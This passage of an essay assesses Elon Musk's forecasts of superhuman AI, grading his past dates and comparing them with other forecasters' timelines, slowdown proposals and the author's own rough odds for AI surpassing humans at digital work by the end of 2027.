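| 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | Before the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| May 2022 | Artificial general intelligence | 2029 | Not yet due |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 | Wrong |
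| 2025 | AI "smarter than any human at anything" | 2025, or 2026 "for sure" | Due this month, almost certainly wrong |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Later date still open |
| February 2026 | AI that can do what a person at a computer can | End of 2026 | Due this month, very probably wrong |
| August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Open |

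A survey of more than 350 AI researchers gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at all tasks within 45 years, according to Teslarati's *Musk predicts AI will be better than humans at everything in 2030*. Musk responded in 2017 that 2030 to 2040 was more likely because "progress is exponential", as quoted by Fortune (2022). His forecast included physical work, so it could still be right if AI overtakes people at digital tasks in 2027 and at physical work in 2035.

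Three years later he expected vastly smarter AI in "less than five years", according to The Independent. In 2022 he told Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that artificial general intelligence would most likely arrive by 2029 (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*).

Musk gave two slightly different dates in a single interview in April 2024. Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, quotes him as guessing that AI smarter than any one human would come "probably around the end of next year". When the interviewer asked about artificial general intelligence, which Musk defined as AI smarter than the smartest human, he answered "probably next year, within two years", according to BusinessLIVE (2024). The second answer extends to April 2026.

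AI missed both dates. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection that grades old forecasts and gathers new ones, rates a shorter version of this forecast "mostly false", and adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Although "smarter" is a vague word, AI was plainly not better than every human at everything. In October 2025, the best agent matched freelancers on only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

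### Does the date move closer or further away?

Musk's predicted date has moved both closer and further away. Mehta writes that his forecasts have "repeatedly moved closer" and gives his appearance at Davos in January 2026 as an example. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Musk said there that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of 2026 and would arrive "no later than next year" (2027). In 2024 he had expected it around the end of 2025, so the Davos forecast was at least a year later.

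Marcus claims the opposite, that Musk repeats old forecasts and quietly pushes the dates back. This is true of the forecasts since 2024 but not of the earlier ones. Between 2017 and 2020, Musk brought the date forward by at least five years. In 2022 he pushed it back to 2029, and in 2024 he brought it forward again by more than three years.

Since April 2024, Musk has postponed the deadline by almost as much time as has passed. It was nearly 21 months away then. By the end of August 2026, almost 29 months later, he had postponed it by 24 months, so it was still 16 months away. The two forecasts aren't identical. The newer one covers only digital tasks, but "superhuman" at "anything" is a more definite claim than "smarter".

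### A forecast that falls due this month

Musk's most useful earlier forecast is from February 2026, because it is nearly the same as the August one but has a deadline a year earlier. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he would be surprised if "digital human emulation" had not been solved by the end of 2026, meaning AI that could do "anything that a human with access to a computer could do". He said this was the most AI could do without physical robots, the same boundary he later drew with his remark about shaping atoms.

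The February forecast only requires AI to match a person, and Musk didn't say which person. His first example was customer service, which he thought people of average intelligence could do, and he expected AI to progress from that to designing computer chips. Even on a generous interpretation, the forecast has not come true, and very little can change before 31 December. In November the best system matched freelancers on 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and in October Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the leading models' work on every task it tried.

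Forecasts phrased as "I'd be surprised" should sometimes turn out wrong. Still, if AI can't do everything an ordinary office worker can do by the end of 2026, it will have twelve months to match people at the remaining tasks and then surpass them. That is a lot to expect in a year, though AI's results on freelance projects improved enormously over the past year.

### Unanswered bets and business interests

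Marcus has tried to get Musk to bet on these forecasts since 2022. He first offered $100,000, and the stake grew to $500,000 as Wadhwa and others joined. Musk would have won if AI managed at least three of five tasks: cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and four that Marcus later reused in his bet with Brundage. In 2024 Marcus offered a million dollars, and investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising it to $10 million. Musk replied to neither offer.

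Musk's silence on Marcus's bets is weak evidence that he doubts his own forecasts, since he may just not want to give Marcus the attention. He might even have won the first bet. In early January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. But his silence left no agreed standard for judging his forecasts, so he could move from one vague milestone to the next without being held to any of them.

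Marcus also argues that Musk's forecasts are wrong in a direction that helps his share prices. Musk has a large financial interest in people believing them. When he made the April 2024 forecast, he was trying to raise billions of dollars for xAI and increase its valuation to $18 billion, according to Morris (2024). In the February podcast he said that a company with a working digital human would have access to "trillions of dollars of revenue". His rocket company, SpaceX, now has an AI division too, and by August 2026 it had bought the coding company Cursor for $60 billion, as Landymore reported.

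But money can't fully explain his short timelines, because he was giving them before he had an AI company to promote. *Musk on AGI Timeframes* preserves a 2014 comment in which he put the risk of something seriously dangerous happening with AI within five years, or "10 years at most". He may just be optimistic about the speed of progress. At Davos he said that for quality of life it is "better to err on the side of being an optimist and wrong", which may be good advice, but it is a poor way to choose a forecast date.

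Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, concludes that a timeline from Musk "means nothing". Taken literally, this is about right, and it has a precise meaning in probability:

odds after the forecast = odds before it × (chance he would make it if AI will succeed) / (chance he would make it if AI will fail)

If Musk would have posted much the same sentence in either case, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. His post therefore shouldn't make anyone more or less confident that AI will be superhuman by the end of 2027. Someone who predicts rain every day will often be wrong but will still be right on the days when it rains. The post might be evidence if he had seen unreleased models that justified the date, but he had the same kind of access in 2024.

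### Careful forecasters who expected too little

In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI agents would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours, though the true figure could have been anything from 5.3 to 66 hours. By 5 March Cotra had raised her end-of-year guess to more than 100 hours, as she explained in Planned Obsolescence.

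Her new guess looks much closer, since extending METR's November results at the latest pace gives a horizon of about 86 hours at the end of the year. METR has changed its tasks since January, so the comparison is rough, but her first forecast was clearly too low. Unlike Musk, she had stated a number and a range, so she could see within weeks that she was wrong and by how much.

Many other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like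 the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

According to Todd, the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and anyone who had expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well. By that rule, Musk's 16-month forecast would come true between the end of 2027 and August 2030. One forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took about 18 months, the top of that range. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and by September 2026 it was doing so at Anthropic itself.

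*2025 in AI predictions* seems to contradict Todd, since it found that most forecasts about 2025 had overestimated AI. The two probably differ because Todd mainly scored panels that had predicted benchmark results, revenue and other measurable quantities, while *2025 in AI predictions* collected striking public claims. One was that the agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. People who make such claims tend to be unusually impressed by AI already.

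Musk's forecast is much more like the claim about Manus. Forecasters have recently been too cautious about tasks that a computer can score, while predictions that AI would soon do whole jobs have mostly been premature. "Anything digital" includes both, so his forecast also requires AI to do whole jobs, where progress has been slower.

Marcus's record is mixed. He correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage by the end of 2025. But Todd reports that when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted world-class AI mathematicians within a year, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

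### What other forecasters are predicting

Most published forecasts are about something narrower than Musk's, usually the automation of AI research. The table compares some of them.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or odds | Compared with "anything digital" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | Much narrower |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Nearly as broad |
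| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | AI that fully automates AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Much narrower |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Nearly as broad |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 | Much narrower |
| Metaculus users, January 2025 | AI does at least eight of ten tasks in the Marcus–Brundage bet | 17% by the end of 2027 | Narrower, but very hard |

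The AI Futures Project's forecast is the most favourable to Musk. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a superhuman AI researcher as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters used several methods to estimate when this will happen, and their results range from February 2027 to mid-2028. They were influenced most by METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. They calculated that AI's help alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large from AI by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

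The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a long way in both directions. In December 2025 the group released a model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. With Eli Lifland's median settings, it put the superhuman AI researcher in March 2032. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) was moving the dates earlier again, and by November all of the group's forecasters thought 2027 likely. Unlike Musk, they explain each change, and they are right to respond to new evidence. But a forecast that moves by almost five years in eleven months could easily move again, particularly when so much depends on one report about one company.

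In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some people are overreacting. He considers superintelligence in 2027 a real possibility but does not expect it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, discussed the same question in late November with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo put the chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Musk's deadline is a year earlier, so Erdil's odds for the end of 2027 must be lower. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

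Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can keep speeding up AI research without more computing power or new real-world data. If it can, each better model would help produce the next one sooner, and ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident of that. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as slow learning from experience to disappear quickly once AI does all the research. Musk's forecast depends heavily on the answer, because at the current pace of progress AI would probably still not be superhuman at some digital tasks at the end of 2027.

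The Metaculus figure for the bet is nearly two years old and comes from only 54 forecasters, so it is a poor guide to the current odds. Surveys of AI researchers are broader but also old. In late 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Their question included physical tasks, which should make the odds lower than for Musk's forecast. Researchers badly underestimated progress in mathematics, so they would presumably give higher odds today.

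Anthropic expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can use every interface available to a person doing digital work. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that this is unlikely to come true. If Anthropic's forecast fails, Musk's stronger one will have less than a year left.

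### What could speed AI up or slow it down?

AI's help with research is the main reason to expect faster progress. If METR is right about Anthropic and the effect keeps growing, extending the trends from 2025 and 2026 will underestimate what AI can do by the end of 2027. If the gains fade because researchers run out of easy improvements, that estimate may be about right.

Computing power could limit progress. At Davos, Musk called electricity the limiting factor for AI and said that companies would be making more chips than they could turn on, perhaps before the end of 2026. An electricity shortage would mostly limit how many agents can run at once, which doesn't matter for a forecast about ability. But developers also need electricity to train new models and test ideas, so a serious shortage could delay the systems Musk predicts.

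Companies or governments might also choose to slow AI down. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Musk backed him, according to Axios. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed that the US government be able to block risky training, and that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. With two such waits, developers would go without their newest model's help for four to six of the thirteen months left before the end of 2027. At the end of November, The Next Web reported, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and go past them only after showing adequate safeguards.

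Neither plan was in force in early December, and new laws usually take longer than a few months. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture". But the AI Futures Project's odds assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Musk's forecast doesn't include that condition. His forecast would still be wrong if a pause he supported kept AI below the predicted level until 2028.

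### Rough odds for the two readings

A chance of about 20% seems reasonable for AI that beats top experts at virtually all digital tasks by the end of 2027. This is well below the AI Futures Project's range because progress could slow and predictions about whole jobs have often been premature. It is higher than Erdil's odds imply because forecasters have often underestimated AI recently.

The broad reading is somewhat easier to satisfy and has perhaps a one-in-four chance, since AI would only have to beat typical professionals at nearly all digital work. The strict reading allows no exceptions. If AI did beat top experts at virtually everything, there might be a one-in-five chance that no person or team could do any digital task better, which would make the strict reading about 4% likely.
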